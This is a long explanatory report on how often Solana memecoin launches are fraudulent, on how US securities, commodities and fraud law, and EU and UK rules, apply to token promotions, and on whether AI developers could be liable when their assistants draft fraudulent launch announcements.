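The evidence suggests that between 16% and about 80% of Solana tokens that reach an exchange are fraudulent. The low estimate misses cases where promoters sold hidden holdings, and the high estimate includes coins that simply flopped. The 93% figure is less useful because it can include people who withdrew their own money. For tokens that never leave Pump.fun, the studies mostly measure failure and don't establish a fraud rate.

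None of these studies looked at requests to AI assistants, so their figures don't measure what share of those requests is fraudulent. Many fraudulent launches may not involve much writing, since a creator who launches dozens of coins with a name and a picture has little need for a white paper. Only 19.0% of the rug pulls that Chen and colleagues labelled listed an account on X, and 14.3% listed a website. Fewer than a third of those website links led to a real, working project site, which is about 4% of all the labelled tokens. Some of the others may have used Telegram, which the researchers didn't check.

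Honest beginners may ask more questions than people on their fiftieth launch, and some people who ask for a white paper never create a token, both of which would lower the fraudulent share of requests. But a fraud that depends on persuasion needs more text than a joke coin does, possibly in several languages, which would raise the share. Fraudsters may also avoid assistants that refuse them, so the share could differ between assistants.

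An AI developer could try to measure the share of launches that are fraudulent from its own records. It would have to match conversations to the tokens that people later launched, which is difficult when a request doesn't include a contract address. It would then have to decide which of those tokens were frauds, and classifying them by price or liquidity alone would count honest failures as frauds.

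## When is a token sale a securities offering under US law?

Under US law, a token sale is a securities offering if the seller offers the token as part of an investment contract. Whether the seller has done so depends largely on what they promise. Anyone who offers securities must either register the offering with the SEC, which involves publishing detailed information about the business, or qualify for an exemption. If the seller does neither, buyers can generally sue to get their money back. They can also sue under the securities laws if the seller lied.

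In the Securities Act of 1933, Congress defined a security with a list that includes stocks, bonds and notes. A memecoin is none of these, because it gives the holder no claim on the income or assets of a business. The list also includes "investment contract", a term the Act doesn't define. The Supreme Court supplied the definition in 1946, in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.*

### The Howey test

Howey's company sold small parcels of a Florida citrus grove. Buyers also signed service contracts that gave the seller the exclusive right to manage the land and the buyers a share of the profits. The SEC and CFTC explain in their 2026 release that selling the whole grove to one person who meant to run it might have been an ordinary land sale. The parcel buyers instead depended on the seller's management for their profits, so the Court held that they had bought investment contracts. Courts have since applied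 the same reasoning to beavers, chinchillas and receipts for Scotch whisky.

The Howey test has four parts, and a sale must meet all of them. (Some courts count three, by combining the last two.)

- **An investment of money.** The buyer pays with money or something else of value, such as SOL.
- **A common enterprise.** Many courts require buyers' money to go into one venture, so that they gain or lose together. Some accept a link between each buyer's fortunes and the promoter's.
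- **A reasonable expectation of profit.** People who buy something to use it fall outside the test. In *United Housing Foundation v. Forman* (1975), the Supreme Court held that shares in a housing co-operative weren't securities, and it pointed out that the co-operative's information bulletin repeatedly described the project as non-profit.
- **From the efforts of others.** Someone other than the buyer must do the managerial work that decides whether the venture succeeds. Clerical and technical tasks don't count.

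The SEC had suggested in earlier opinions that a common enterprise wasn't a separate requirement. In the 2026 release, the SEC accepted that it is, because courts had continued to require one.

### Two versions of OTTER

Suppose a creator launches OTTER as a joke. He posts a picture of an otter, opens a liquidity pool, and says that the coin does nothing and that he has no plans for it.

Another team launches OTTER and says it will sell 50 million of its own tokens to pay for a game in which players spend OTTER. It also promises to use the game's income to buy tokens from the pool (a buyback), and it tells buyers that the token's value will rise as the game grows. If the pool holds 400 SOL and 25 million tokens, a buyback of 100 SOL would raise the price by 56%, so the promise gives holders a specific reason to expect a profit.

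| Part of the test | OTTER as a joke | OTTER with a game |
|---|---|---|
| Investment of money | Yes | Yes |
| Common enterprise | Probably not, because the buyers' SOL stays in the pool and pays for no venture | Probably, because the team uses the proceeds to build one game that affects every holder |
| Expectation of profit | Many buyers hope for one, but the creator has given them no reason to expect it | Yes, the team has told them to expect it |
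| Efforts of others | No | Yes, the team builds the game and runs the buybacks |

Both versions can use the same contract and the same pool, and a buyer could make or lose the same amount on either. A buyer of the joke coin might argue that the pool is a common enterprise, since it holds everyone's SOL and the price is the same for all. He would still have to show that he expected to profit from the creator's work.

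Promises between these two extremes are harder to classify. A creator who promises buybacks without a game needs little managerial skill to carry them out, but he is still telling buyers that he will spend money to raise the price.

### The 2025 staff statement on meme coins

On 27 February 2025, the staff of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, which reviews companies' disclosures, published its view that typical memecoins aren't securities. The staff's definition of a memecoin was close to the one in the 2026 release. The staff wrote that people buy memecoins mainly for entertainment, social interaction and culture, and that speculation drives their value, as it does for collectibles.

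The staff reasoned that there is no common enterprise because promoters don't pool buyers' funds to develop the coin or a related business. It argued that any profit comes from trading and market sentiment, not from the efforts of others, and that hype and listings alone probably don't give buyers a reasonable expectation of profit from the promoter's efforts. The staff concluded that sellers don't need to register sales of such coins, and that the federal securities laws don't protect the people who buy them.

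Commissioner Hester Peirce, who led the SEC's crypto task force, said in Axios' *Why the SEC staff ruled out actions on meme coins* (2025) that the statement was partly a way to clear the question off the agency's agenda, since it had a lot of other work. Cieplak, Fallon and colleagues (2025), in *SEC Staff Clarifies That Meme Coins Are Not Securities*, pointed out that most memecoins would also fall outside the SEC's power to enforce against fraud. This left open who would oversee them, though other fraud laws still apply.

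The staff warned that calling something a memecoin doesn't exempt it. Its view didn't cover coins that differ from its description, or products labeled "meme coins" to evade the securities laws. The OTTER team with a game would therefore get no protection from calling its token a memecoin. Cooley (2025) noted that applying the guidance might be harder than it looks because, according to a footnote, the staff's view doesn't settle the status of any particular coin.

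### Crenshaw's dissent

Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw responded the same day with "What Does it Meme?", which Mayer Brown's *SEC Staff Statement on Meme Coins and Commissioner Crenshaw's Response* (2025) calls strongly worded. She argued that the staff had taken an incomplete and unsupported view of the law to put a whole category of products beyond the SEC's reach. She also objected that the staff hadn't clearly defined a memecoin.

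The staff's argument is partly circular. The staff describes a memecoin as something whose promoter makes no managerial effort, then concludes that buyers can't be relying on such efforts. That conclusion holds for the joke version of OTTER, but the argument doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular coin fits the description.

Promotion is the hardest part of the argument. Courts look for the efforts that decide success, and a promoter's publicity may decide whether a memecoin succeeds. A promoter who holds 100 million tokens also has a strong reason to keep publicizing the coin. But an art dealer can make a painter fashionable without turning the paintings into securities. That comparison fits best when the promoter hasn't committed to keep promoting the coin, and it is weaker if he sells the coin by describing the advertising campaign he will run with the proceeds.

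### The SEC and CFTC interpretation of March 2026

On 17 March 2026, the SEC's commissioners issued an interpretation, Release 33-11412, which took effect on 23 March. The CFTC, which regulates commodity derivatives, added guidance that it would apply its own law consistently with the SEC's view. The release sorts crypto assets into five categories.

| Category | What it covers | Example | Is the asset itself a security? |
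|---|---|---|---|
| Digital commodities | Tokens that get their value from a working crypto system and from supply and demand | Bitcoin | No |
| Digital collectibles | Art, game items, memecoins | WIF | No |
| Digital tools | Tickets, memberships, credentials | Ethereum Name Service domain names | No |
| Stablecoins | Tokens designed to hold a steady value | Dollar payment stablecoins | Depends on the coin |
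| Digital securities | Stocks, bonds and other securities in token form | Tokenized shares | Yes |

A memecoin can move from collectible to commodity if someone later builds a working system in which people use it.

The category doesn't settle whether a sale is a securities offering, because someone can sell an asset that isn't a security as part of an investment contract. According to the release, this happens when an issuer persuades people to invest in a common enterprise by promising managerial work from which they would reasonably expect to profit. The release sets out what makes that expectation reasonable:

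- **Who makes the promise.** It must come from the issuer or someone acting for it. If an OTTER fan invents a rumour about a game, that doesn't create an investment contract unless the team authorised the rumour or colluded in spreading it.
- **When they make it.** The buyer must receive the promise before or during the sale. If the joke creator announces a game in June, his sales in May don't become securities offerings, but his sales in July might.
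- **Where they make it.** White papers, official websites, the project's usual social media accounts and private messages to buyers can all create the expectation.
- **How specific it is.** A plan with milestones, a timetable, named staff, funding and an explanation of how holders will profit is likely to create one. A vague promise with no workable plan probably isn't.

Under the last factor, a team that publishes a budget and a timetable for its game is more likely to be selling securities than a promoter who writes "huge utility coming soon" and has no plan. The Commission reasons that a sensible buyer wouldn't expect profits from a vague claim. But frauds often depend on less cautious buyers, and if no security is involved, those buyers can't use the securities laws against a promoter who lied to them. The Commission still encourages issuers who make promises to spell out the work, timetable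 and resources, and to announce when they have finished.

### When the investment contract ends

An investment contract ends when buyers can no longer reasonably expect the issuer to do the promised work, for example because the issuer has finished it. If OTTER's team promised a game in which players can spend the token and has delivered one, the team's later token sales needn't be securities offerings, even if it still does minor maintenance. Whether the game counts as finished depends on how the team described it, so a vague description is easier to meet.

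The contract can also end because the team fails to do what it promised. The team might announce publicly and unambiguously that it has given up, or it might go so long without doing the work, or saying it still plans to, that investors can see the work won't be done. Even then, earlier buyers can still sue over an unregistered sale, and the team may still be liable for false statements. Until the contract ends, it can pass from one holder to the next, so someone who buys OTTER from a stranger may also be buying a security.

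The Commission sets no fixed period of silence after which the investment contract ends. According to Davis Polk, the most prominent question the interpretation leaves open is when and how long a token remains subject to an investment contract. A promoter who is slowly abandoning a project could keep the contract from ending by posting an occasional "update" while he sells his tokens.

### From initial coin offerings to the SEC's retreat

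In an initial coin offering (ICO), a project raises money by selling newly created tokens to the public. ICOs boomed in 2017. That July, the SEC published a report on The DAO, an investment fund run through smart contracts, and concluded that its tokens had been sold as investment contracts. The SEC then developed its position mostly by suing issuers, which some commissioners criticised as "regulation by enforcement". According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC's Corporation Finance Staff says the offer and sale of "Meme Coins"* (2025), SEC chairs Jay Clayton and Gary Gensler both took the view that the Securities Act covered most, if not all, interchangeable crypto tokens.

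*SEC v. LBRY* (2022) shows how much promotional text could matter. LBRY was building a publishing network on which people could spend its token, LBC, and argued that it had sold LBC for use. Judge Paul Barbadoro, in the federal court in New Hampshire, ruled for the SEC because LBRY's public statements had led buyers to expect LBC to gain value as the company developed the network. It made no difference that some people had bought LBC to use it, or that LBRY had told buyers LBC wasn't an investment. The judge added that even if LBRY had never said so, keeping hundreds of millions of tokens for itself signalled that it would work to raise their value.

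This last point makes the joke version of OTTER less safe if its creator keeps a large holding, although LBRY also had a network to build. The SEC's 2026 interpretation puts more weight on explicit promises and lists LBC, LBRY's token, as a digital commodity. That listing is compatible with the ruling against LBRY, because the judge ruled on how LBRY had sold the token, and the SEC was classifying the token itself.

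The SEC changed course in January 2025, when Acting Chairman Mark Uyeda set up the task force that Peirce led. On the day the staff published its memecoin statement, the SEC announced it was dropping its lawsuit against Coinbase, a large US crypto exchange. Mola (2026), in *How SEC's Federal Crypto Enforcement Docket Is Changing*, treats the agency's litigation decisions as further evidence of its new priorities under Chairman Paul Atkins.

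### Which of these texts bind a court

The SEC's retreat changes whom the agency sues, but courts still apply the statute and Howey when buyers sue. The texts discussed so far differ greatly in legal force.

| Text | Who issued it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Securities Act of 1933 | Congress | Binds everyone until Congress amends it |
| *Howey* | Supreme Court | Binds the SEC and every court that applies the Act |
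| *SEC v. LBRY* | A federal trial court | Binds the parties; other judges may follow it |
| 2026 interpretation | SEC commissioners, with CFTC guidance | The agencies have said that they will follow it; courts needn't |
| 2025 staff statement | SEC staff | None, and the 2026 interpretation has superseded it |

The interpretation acknowledges that it doesn't replace *Howey*. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges have had to decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive.

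Trial judges can also disagree. In *SEC v. Ripple Labs* (July 2023), Judge Analisa Torres held that the company's sales of its XRP token to anonymous buyers on exchanges weren't investment contracts, partly because those buyers couldn't know whether their money went to the company. Later that month, in *SEC v. Terraform Labs*, Judge Jed Rakoff of the same New York court declined to distinguish between buyers by how they had acquired their tokens. People who buy OTTER from a pool don't know whose tokens they are getting either, so the outcome of their case could depend on which approach the judge takes.

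### The Pump.fun class action

On 30 January 2025, four weeks before the staff statement, a buyer filed a class action in New York against Baton Corporation, the British company behind Pump.fun, and its founders. The complaint in *Aguilar v. Baton Corporation* alleges that tokens created on Pump.fun are unregistered securities, and that the company worked with influencers to issue and market them and collected nearly $500 million in fees. In July 2025 the plaintiffs added RICO claims and more defendants, including Solana Labs, which develops software for the Solana blockchain.

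The case tests the SEC staff's view because private plaintiffs don't need the SEC to agree with them. They must still show why buyers would expect profits from someone else's managerial efforts. The creator of a typical Pump.fun coin writes a short description that doesn't promise any work, and creators say different things about their coins, so it is difficult to argue that all coins on the site are securities.

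Although the coins differ, the plaintiffs can rely on what Pump.fun does for every coin. It runs the bonding curve, moves successful coins into a liquidity pool and promotes the site where people trade them. Without that work, most of the coins would have no market. But much of it is automatic, and courts have held that technical tasks aren't managerial efforts, even when a scheme can't make a profit without them. The marketing allegations may be more useful to the plaintiffs. Under the 2026 interpretation, an issuer's agents and affiliates count as the issuer, and a promise by a third party counts if the issuer colluded in it. A judge who found that influencers had made specific promises on behalf of particular coins could treat those coins as securities without accepting the claim about the others.

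### The SEC's proposed rules

On 18 August 2026, the SEC proposed Regulation Crypto Assets, a set of rules for selling tokens under investment contracts. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes New "Regulation Crypto Assets"* (2026) describes it as the agency's first offering regime specifically for crypto. The joke version of OTTER wouldn't need these rules, but the team with a game might.

That team could use a startup exemption to raise up to $5 million over up to four years. According to Mondaq's *The SEC Proposes A Rule-Based Exit From Investment-Contract Treatment* (2026), it would have to notify the SEC, publish information about the project and update that information each year with any important changes. It could use the exemption only once for the same or a very similar token, which would make it less useful to someone launching dozens of near-identical coins.

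A second exemption would allow larger offerings, in tiers of up to $20 million and up to $75 million a year, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Proposed SEC Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026). Issuers would have to provide financial statements and get the SEC's approval before selling. Fraud rules would apply to offerings under both exemptions. Latham & Watkins' *SEC Proposes Tailored Exemptions for Cryptoasset Offerings* (2026) adds that the proposed rules would override most state registration requirements but leave states free to pursue fraud.

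The proposal would also create a formal way to end an investment contract. Once OTTER's team had finished or permanently stopped the promised work and made no new promises, it could file a Form TR certifying this. The SEC could challenge the filing, and buyers could still argue in court that the token was a security.

Public comments closed on 20 October 2026, and the rules were still a proposal in early December. Dechert's *Hurtling Into 2027* (2026), a survey of SEC plans that affect investment funds, suggests that several of the agency's rules could become final in 2027. Atkins is also planning rules for company shares in token form, according to The Block's *SEC Chair Atkins signals broader tokenized securities rulemaking in coming months* (2026), but these would have little effect on someone launching a memecoin.

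### The CLARITY Act in Congress

The CLARITY Act, a bill to divide oversight of crypto between the SEC and the CFTC, would cover much more than the sale of new tokens. The House passed it 294 to 134 in July 2025. On 15 September 2026, a Senate motion to advance it failed 49 to 50, short of the 60 votes it needed. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that Democrats and a handful of Republicans opposed it.

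Memecoins contributed to the defeat of the CLARITY Act. The German article *Krypto-Gesetz CLARITY Act gescheitert* reports that Democratic negotiators said they had blocked the bill over unresolved ethics questions about Donald Trump's crypto wealth. A document on the Senate Banking Committee's website says the coins launched around Trump's inauguration were reportedly worth a combined $9.5 billion by the afternoon of 20 January 2025. Christopher Giancarlo, a former CFTC chairman, said he was glad the bill had failed because it had become too complicated and the agencies already had the powers they needed, but he also called the Trump-linked memecoins unwise.

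Atkins argued in August that only a statute could make the rules last, since a later administration can withdraw what an agency has adopted. Someone selling a token with a multi-year roadmap therefore runs the risk that the SEC will change its view before the work is finished. MeriTalk's *Barr Looks to SEC, CFTC to Advance Crypto Regulation* (2026) reports that Senator-elect Andy Barr wants the agencies to use the failed bill as a blueprint in the meantime. He hopes to find common ground in the next Congress with Elizabeth Warren, a crypto sceptic who is expected to chair the Senate Banking Committee.

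## Which laws apply to a token that is not a security?

Deceiving people to get their money is illegal whatever they are buying. Even if OTTER isn't a security, federal prosecutors can charge its creator with fraud, and the CFTC, state attorneys general and buyers can sue him. The laws they can use differ mainly in how much an accuser must prove about what the promoter knew.

### Wire fraud

Wire fraud is the usual federal charge against a dishonest token promoter. Prosecutors must prove that the promoter took part in a scheme to get money or property through false statements, that the statements were material (capable of influencing a buyer's decision), that he intended to defraud, and that he used an interstate or international electronic communication to do it. A post on X or a Telegram message normally satisfies the last requirement. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

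To prove wire fraud, prosecutors don't have to show that any particular buyer relied on the lie. Hayden Davis's best argument against the LIBRA buyers was that the lead plaintiff hadn't identified a statement by Davis that he relied on. That argument would help Davis much less in a criminal trial. Intent is the harder part to prove. A creator who meant to build OTTER's game but ran out of money hasn't committed wire fraud. "OTTER to the moon" is also too vague to count as a false statement of fact.

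SafeMoon's executives told buyers that the token's liquidity pool was locked, a claim many token promoters make, but they kept access to it and took out millions of dollars. In May 2025 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted the chief executive, Braden Karony, of conspiracy to commit securities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, and only the securities charge required SafeMoon to be a security.

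### The CFTC's powers over commodities

The CFTC can't make OTTER's creator register or publish anything, but it can pursue fraud and manipulation in sales of the commodity itself, not only in derivatives. Under its Rule 180.1, the agency must show that someone intentionally or recklessly used a deceptive scheme or made a material false or misleading statement in connection with a commodity sale. Recklessness is easier to prove than the intent that wire fraud requires.

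In 2021 the CFTC sued John McAfee, the antivirus pioneer, and his associate Jimmy Watson over a pump-and-dump that included Dogecoin. It alleged that the two secretly bought tokens, that McAfee recommended the tokens on Twitter as long-term investments, and that they sold as the price rose. McAfee died that year. Watson settled in 2022 and agreed to hand over his profits and pay a penalty.

A defendant could argue that a coin like OTTER isn't a commodity, because the legal definition covers goods in which people trade futures and nobody trades OTTER futures. A federal judge in Massachusetts rejected that argument in 2018 in a case about a token called My Big Coin, holding that Bitcoin futures were enough because both were virtual currencies. Other judges don't have to follow her ruling. WYSO's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports that the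 failed CLARITY Act would have given the CFTC most of the oversight of crypto, and describes the CFTC as a far smaller regulator than the SEC.

### State law and New York's rug-pull bill

Every state prohibits fraud, and New York gives its attorney general unusually strong powers to pursue it. The Martin Act, which covers commodities as well as securities, lets her bring a civil case without proving that the seller intended to deceive or that anyone relied on the seller's statements. In March 2025 the crypto company Galaxy Digital agreed to pay $200 million to settle her claims over a token called Luna. She alleged that Galaxy had bought Luna at a discount and promoted it publicly without disclosing that it was selling.

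Buyers who sue for ordinary fraud have a harder task, because they must show that the promoter knowingly made a false statement and that they lost money by reasonably relying on it.

The New York State Assembly bill *An Act to amend the penal law* (2025) would also make rug pulling a specific crime. A developer would commit it if, intending to defraud, he misled people about a token's development, utility or purpose and then sold a significant part of his holding or abandoned the project. His actions, rather than general market conditions, would have to be the main cause of a substantial loss in the token's value. The maximum penalty would be 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine.

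The bill exempts a developer who sells according to a plan he disclosed when the token first went on sale. That would probably protect an OTTER creator who announced on the first day that he would sell his 100 million tokens, if the announcement was specific enough. The bill also exempts sales consistent with reasonable business operations, and a promoter who sells slowly might try to use that exemption.

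The bill's definition fits memecoins badly. If a promoter falsely claims that "the team holds no tokens", that is a lie about who owns the supply, and it may not count as a lie about development, utility or purpose. Prosecutors might then have to use the bill's broader offence of "virtual token fraud", which covers any deceptive practice in a token sale and overlaps heavily with existing fraud law.

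Neither chamber's version appears to have become law. BillTrack50's *NY S07824* (2025) showed that on 1 June 2026 the Senate version was still in committee, where it had been since January. The legislature adjourned for the year a few days later (Newsday, 2026).

### The FBI's NexFundAI token

A market maker is a firm that continually offers to buy and sell an asset so that other people can trade it easily. This is lawful, but some crypto market makers also sold wash trading. In 2024 the FBI caught several of them by creating a fake company, NexFundAI, with a website and an Ethereum token that traded on Uniswap. People posing as the company's promoters asked market makers about their services.

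Between July and August 2024, an employee of CLS Global, a firm registered in the United Arab Emirates, explained on video calls that its algorithm traded with itself from several wallets so that the activity looked natural. This would attract buyers and help the NexFundAI token meet exchanges' listing requirements. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts reports in *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm Sentenced for Cryptocurrency "Wash Trading"* that the employee also said, "I know that it's wash trading". CLS sent a proposal picturing a dashboard that listed "CLS volume" separately from "external volume", and its traders then began buying and selling the token.

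Liu Zhou, founder of a firm called MyTrade, offered clients a dashboard to set how much wash trading they wanted each day. He told NexFundAI's supposed promoters that the aim was to draw in strangers and profit from their losses. One defendant called himself the "mastermind" and asked for $2,000 upfront, according to Fortune (2024).

On 9 October 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts announced charges against 18 people and companies. It had seized more than $25 million in cryptocurrency and shut down bots that were wash trading about 60 tokens (*Eighteen Individuals and Entities Charged in International Operation*). Three market makers (CLS, MyTrade and ZM Quant) faced charges over NexFundAI, while the rest of the case concerned tokens that the public had bought.

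The largest was Saitama, whose market value peaked at $7.5 billion. Prosecutors alleged that its leaders falsely said they weren't selling their tokens, that regulators had reviewed the business plan, and that the token's code prevented manipulation. The leaders also allegedly coordinated small purchases from many wallets to make it look as if new buyers were arriving. Two people who had worked at Saitama pleaded guilty. The founder of another token, Lillian Finance, was accused only of wire fraud. Prosecutors alleged that he claimed to be a defence contractor who had addressed Congress, and that he kept money meant for charity.

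Zhou pleaded guilty in October 2024. CLS pleaded guilty in January 2025, and in April the court ordered it to pay $428,059 and banned it from US crypto markets for three years. Gotbit, a fourth market maker, which had worked for Saitama, received the heaviest financial penalty. It forfeited about $23 million and had to close, and its founder, Aleksei Andriunin, received eight months in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm "Gotbit" and Founder Sentenced for Market Manipulation*).

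The undercover operation gave prosecutors evidence of intent that isn't on the ledger. Someone who wash trades OTTER with his own script doesn't have to pitch the service to anyone, so prosecutors would have to infer his purpose from the trades, unless he had explained it to a partner or to an AI assistant that kept the conversation.

### The Justice Department's priorities since April 2025

In a memo dated 7 April 2025, "Ending Regulation by Prosecution", Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors to stop bringing cases that effectively impose regulatory frameworks on digital assets (Cohen, Wible and colleagues, *DOJ Announces Policy Ending "Regulation by Prosecution" of Digital Assets*). The Justice Department also disbanded its national crypto enforcement unit (Jakobson, *DoJ Ends 'Regulation by Prosecution,' Disbands National Cryptocurrency Enforcement Unit*).

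Fraud remained a priority under the memo. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the memo shifted attention from crypto intermediaries to people who "victimize digital asset investors" or use crypto for crimes such as terrorism and trafficking. Another firm, Pillsbury, predicted that the practical effect on prosecutions might be limited.

The memo also makes a token's legal category less important in criminal cases. It tells prosecutors to avoid charges that require a court to decide whether a token is a security or a commodity when an adequate alternative, such as wire fraud, is available. The Boston prosecutors had charged market manipulation, a securities offence, as well as wire fraud. In a later undercover operation based in California, prosecutors charged only wire fraud and conspiracy to commit it. The first of the three California indictments came two weeks before the memo,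 so the memo can't explain the whole difference.

That second operation also used tokens created by the FBI. It led to charges against ten people from four firms, including three more Gotbit employees, according to the IRS's *Ten foreign nationals charged in an international operation targeting cryptocurrency market manipulation* (2026). By March 2026, two of the Gotbit employees had pleaded guilty and been sentenced. That month, Singapore extradited three other defendants, two of them chief executives.

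Prosecutors have brought other kinds of crypto fraud cases since the memo. In April 2026, a Texas defendant was sentenced to 23 years for a $20 million fraud, according to Akin Gump (2026). Law360's *Crypto Founder Stole Millions From NFT Investors, Feds Say* reports that in August 2026 prosecutors charged a Miami founder with securities and wire fraud. He had raised more than $10 million for a marketplace for NFTs (tokens that each represent a unique item) and allegedly gambled some of it away. A federal judge also sent a man to prison for using AI cloning software to sell a memecoin's creators a fake celebrity endorsement for about $260,000, according to Phillips (2026) in *Florida man who used AI to impersonate popular online streamer*.

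These cases don't show how many investigations the department dropped or never opened. Most of them also involved professional firms or millions of dollars. A creator who makes 6 SOL from a rug pull, the median that Chen and colleagues traced, probably faces little risk of federal prosecution, even though the same law applies to him.

### EU market-abuse rules and UK promotion rules

The EU and the UK both regulate the promotion of tokens that aren't securities. The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) requires white papers for many tokens and prohibits insider dealing and market manipulation. The UK restricts who may promote crypto.

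| | EU market-abuse rules | UK financial-promotion rules |
|---|---|---|
| What they cover | Insider dealing, wash trading, misleading statements | Any invitation or inducement to buy, made in the course of business |
| Which tokens | Those on a crypto trading platform, or awaiting admission to one | Almost any that people can transfer and exchange for one another |
| Must a statement be misleading? | Usually, and the speaker must have known or ought to have known | No |
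| Penalty for an individual | Fines, with national maximums of at least €5 million | Up to two years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both |
| State in late 2026 | In force since December 2024 | In force since October 2023 |

The EU rules also prohibit someone who holds a token from praising it in the media and profiting from the effect without disclosing the holding. A LIBRA-style launch could break several of these rules. But the rules may not cover OTTER while it trades only in a liquidity pool, because MiCA excludes services that are fully decentralised and have no intermediary. That would leave out the first hours of a launch, when many rug pulls happen. If an exchange agreed to list OTTER, or someone applied for a listing, the rules would also apply to trades in the pool.

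In the UK, a post promoting a token can be illegal even if everything in it is true. The promotion must come from an authorised or suitably registered firm, be approved by an authorised firm, or fall under an exemption. It must also carry a risk warning. The rules apply to posts from abroad that can have an effect in the UK, and the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has warned that a meme can be a promotion. The rules cover only promotions made in the course of business. A student who launches a token as a joke may fall outside them, but a creator who collects a fee on every trade would find that harder to argue.

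The UK is also preparing a wider licensing regime with its own market-abuse rules, due to begin in October 2027. The FCA expected to start taking applications from firms in September 2026, according to Akin Gump's January newsletter (2026).

### Who answers for the text

A promoter is responsible for what he publishes, even if someone else drafted it. If the draft contains a mistake he didn't notice, it matters what an accuser must prove about the promoter's knowledge. For example, an AI assistant might write OTTER's launch announcement and invent a claim that a security firm has audited the contract, and the promoter might post it without reading it.

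He probably hasn't committed wire fraud, because he didn't intend to deceive anyone, although many courts treat reckless indifference to the truth as enough. The CFTC could argue that it was reckless to post an announcement he hadn't read. If the EU rules covered OTTER, it would be enough that he ought to have known the announcement was false. In the UK, he could be liable for the promotion even if the audit were real. If a buyer points out the error and he leaves the post up while selling his tokens, intent becomes much easier to prove.

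A paid writer can also be liable for aiding and abetting. A civil aiding and abetting claim generally requires a fraud by someone else, knowledge of it, and substantial assistance. If a promoter tells a writer that he has hidden 100 million tokens and asks for a post claiming the team holds none, a writer who produces that post meets all three requirements. A writer who believes the claim lacks the required knowledge. Criminal courts also treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge. Similar principles apply to programmers. Matthew Galeotti, a senior Justice Department official, said in August 2025 that writing code without ill intent isn't a crime.

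Office work can count as substantial assistance. In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a federal appeals court held a woman liable for a killing her partner committed during a burglary, although she hadn't been there. She had typed letters and kept accounts for his trade in stolen goods, and the court found that she knew he was involved in some kind of crime and had helped it succeed over several years.

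### Knowledge and assistance in *Twitter v. Taamneh*

The Supreme Court used *Halberstam* as its starting point in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism law. They argued that the companies knew the group used their sites to recruit and raise money but did too little to stop it.

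The Court unanimously ruled for the companies, holding that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrongdoing. Courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so very substantial help can make up for weaker evidence of knowledge, and vice versa. Knowing that some users were terrorists wasn't enough to make the companies liable, because they had given the group no special treatment, their recommendation systems worked the same way for everyone, and the family hadn't closely linked the companies' services to the attack.

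Judge Katherine Polk Failla reached a similar result for token fraud in *Risley v. Uniswap* in March 2026. Buyers of scam tokens had sued the exchange's developer for aiding and abetting the fraud, but she dismissed the claims, reasoning that running a neutral marketplace isn't substantial assistance, even if scam tokens are common there. Croke Fairchild (2026) compares her reasoning to *Taamneh*. According to Mondaq, failing to act counts as assistance only if the defendant meant it to help the fraud or consciously and recklessly breached a duty to act. An appeals court had earlier dismissed the buyers' securities claims, saying "it defies logic" to hold the drafter of a smart contract liable for a third party's misuse of the platform, as the National Law Review reports.

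### Liability of AI developers

Courts have largely not tested how aiding and abetting applies to an AI developer whose model writes a fraudster's announcement. Developers can point out, as Uniswap did, that they offer a general service to everyone and don't know what a particular customer is planning. Their knowledge that some customers commit fraud is the kind of general awareness that was not enough for liability in *Taamneh*.

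The comparison with Uniswap is weaker on the question of assistance. Uniswap's software treated every token alike, but an assistant writes the specific sentences that persuade buyers, which is closer to the typing in *Halberstam*. Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, may not help either because the model produces the text itself, though courts haven't settled that question.

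The closest case involved Rytr, an AI writing service. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Rytr's tool for writing reviews gave customers the means to deceive people, because it invented details the customers hadn't supplied. Rytr settled and accepted an order to stop offering the tool. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside, concluding that its complaint hadn't shown a violation of the law. The case didn't test aiding and abetting, and no court ruled on the FTC's theory.

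Buyers could try negligence or product liability instead, as families have in lawsuits over chatbots and suicide. Those claims don't require the company to know about a particular user's plans. But US courts usually don't allow them when the only harm is lost money, as it would be for OTTER's buyers.

An aiding-and-abetting claim would be stronger if the developer knew about a specific fraud. For example, buyers might send the company OTTER's contract address, evidence that the promoter was lying, and proof that he was using the company's assistant to write his posts. If employees read the complaint and let him continue, the company could no longer claim that it knew only about scams in general. Courts haven't decided whether information processed only by a model counts as the company's knowledge, so the result is less clear if the promoter admits the plan in a conversation that no employee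 reads.

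## What do AI developers' policies say about promoting tokens?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all ban fraud in their usage policies, the rules for what customers may do with their models. None of them bans promoting tokens as such, though OpenAI currently excludes tokens from its own shopping and advertising services.

A developer needs much less evidence than a prosecutor to act against a promoter. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) let the company withhold access whenever it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. It could therefore close the account of OTTER's creator without proving that he meant to deceive buyers. The penalty would also be much smaller, since he would lose only an account and could open one with a competitor.

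### OpenAI's usage policies

The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* took effect on 20 November 2026. It bans using the company's services for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" and for illicit activities, but it doesn't mention crypto, tokens or securities. A false claim that OTTER's pool is locked breaks the rule whatever the token's legal category. A November 2025 copy of the policy has the same wording on fraud, and *We’re updating our Usage Policies* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the latest changes, lists none on fraud or crypto.

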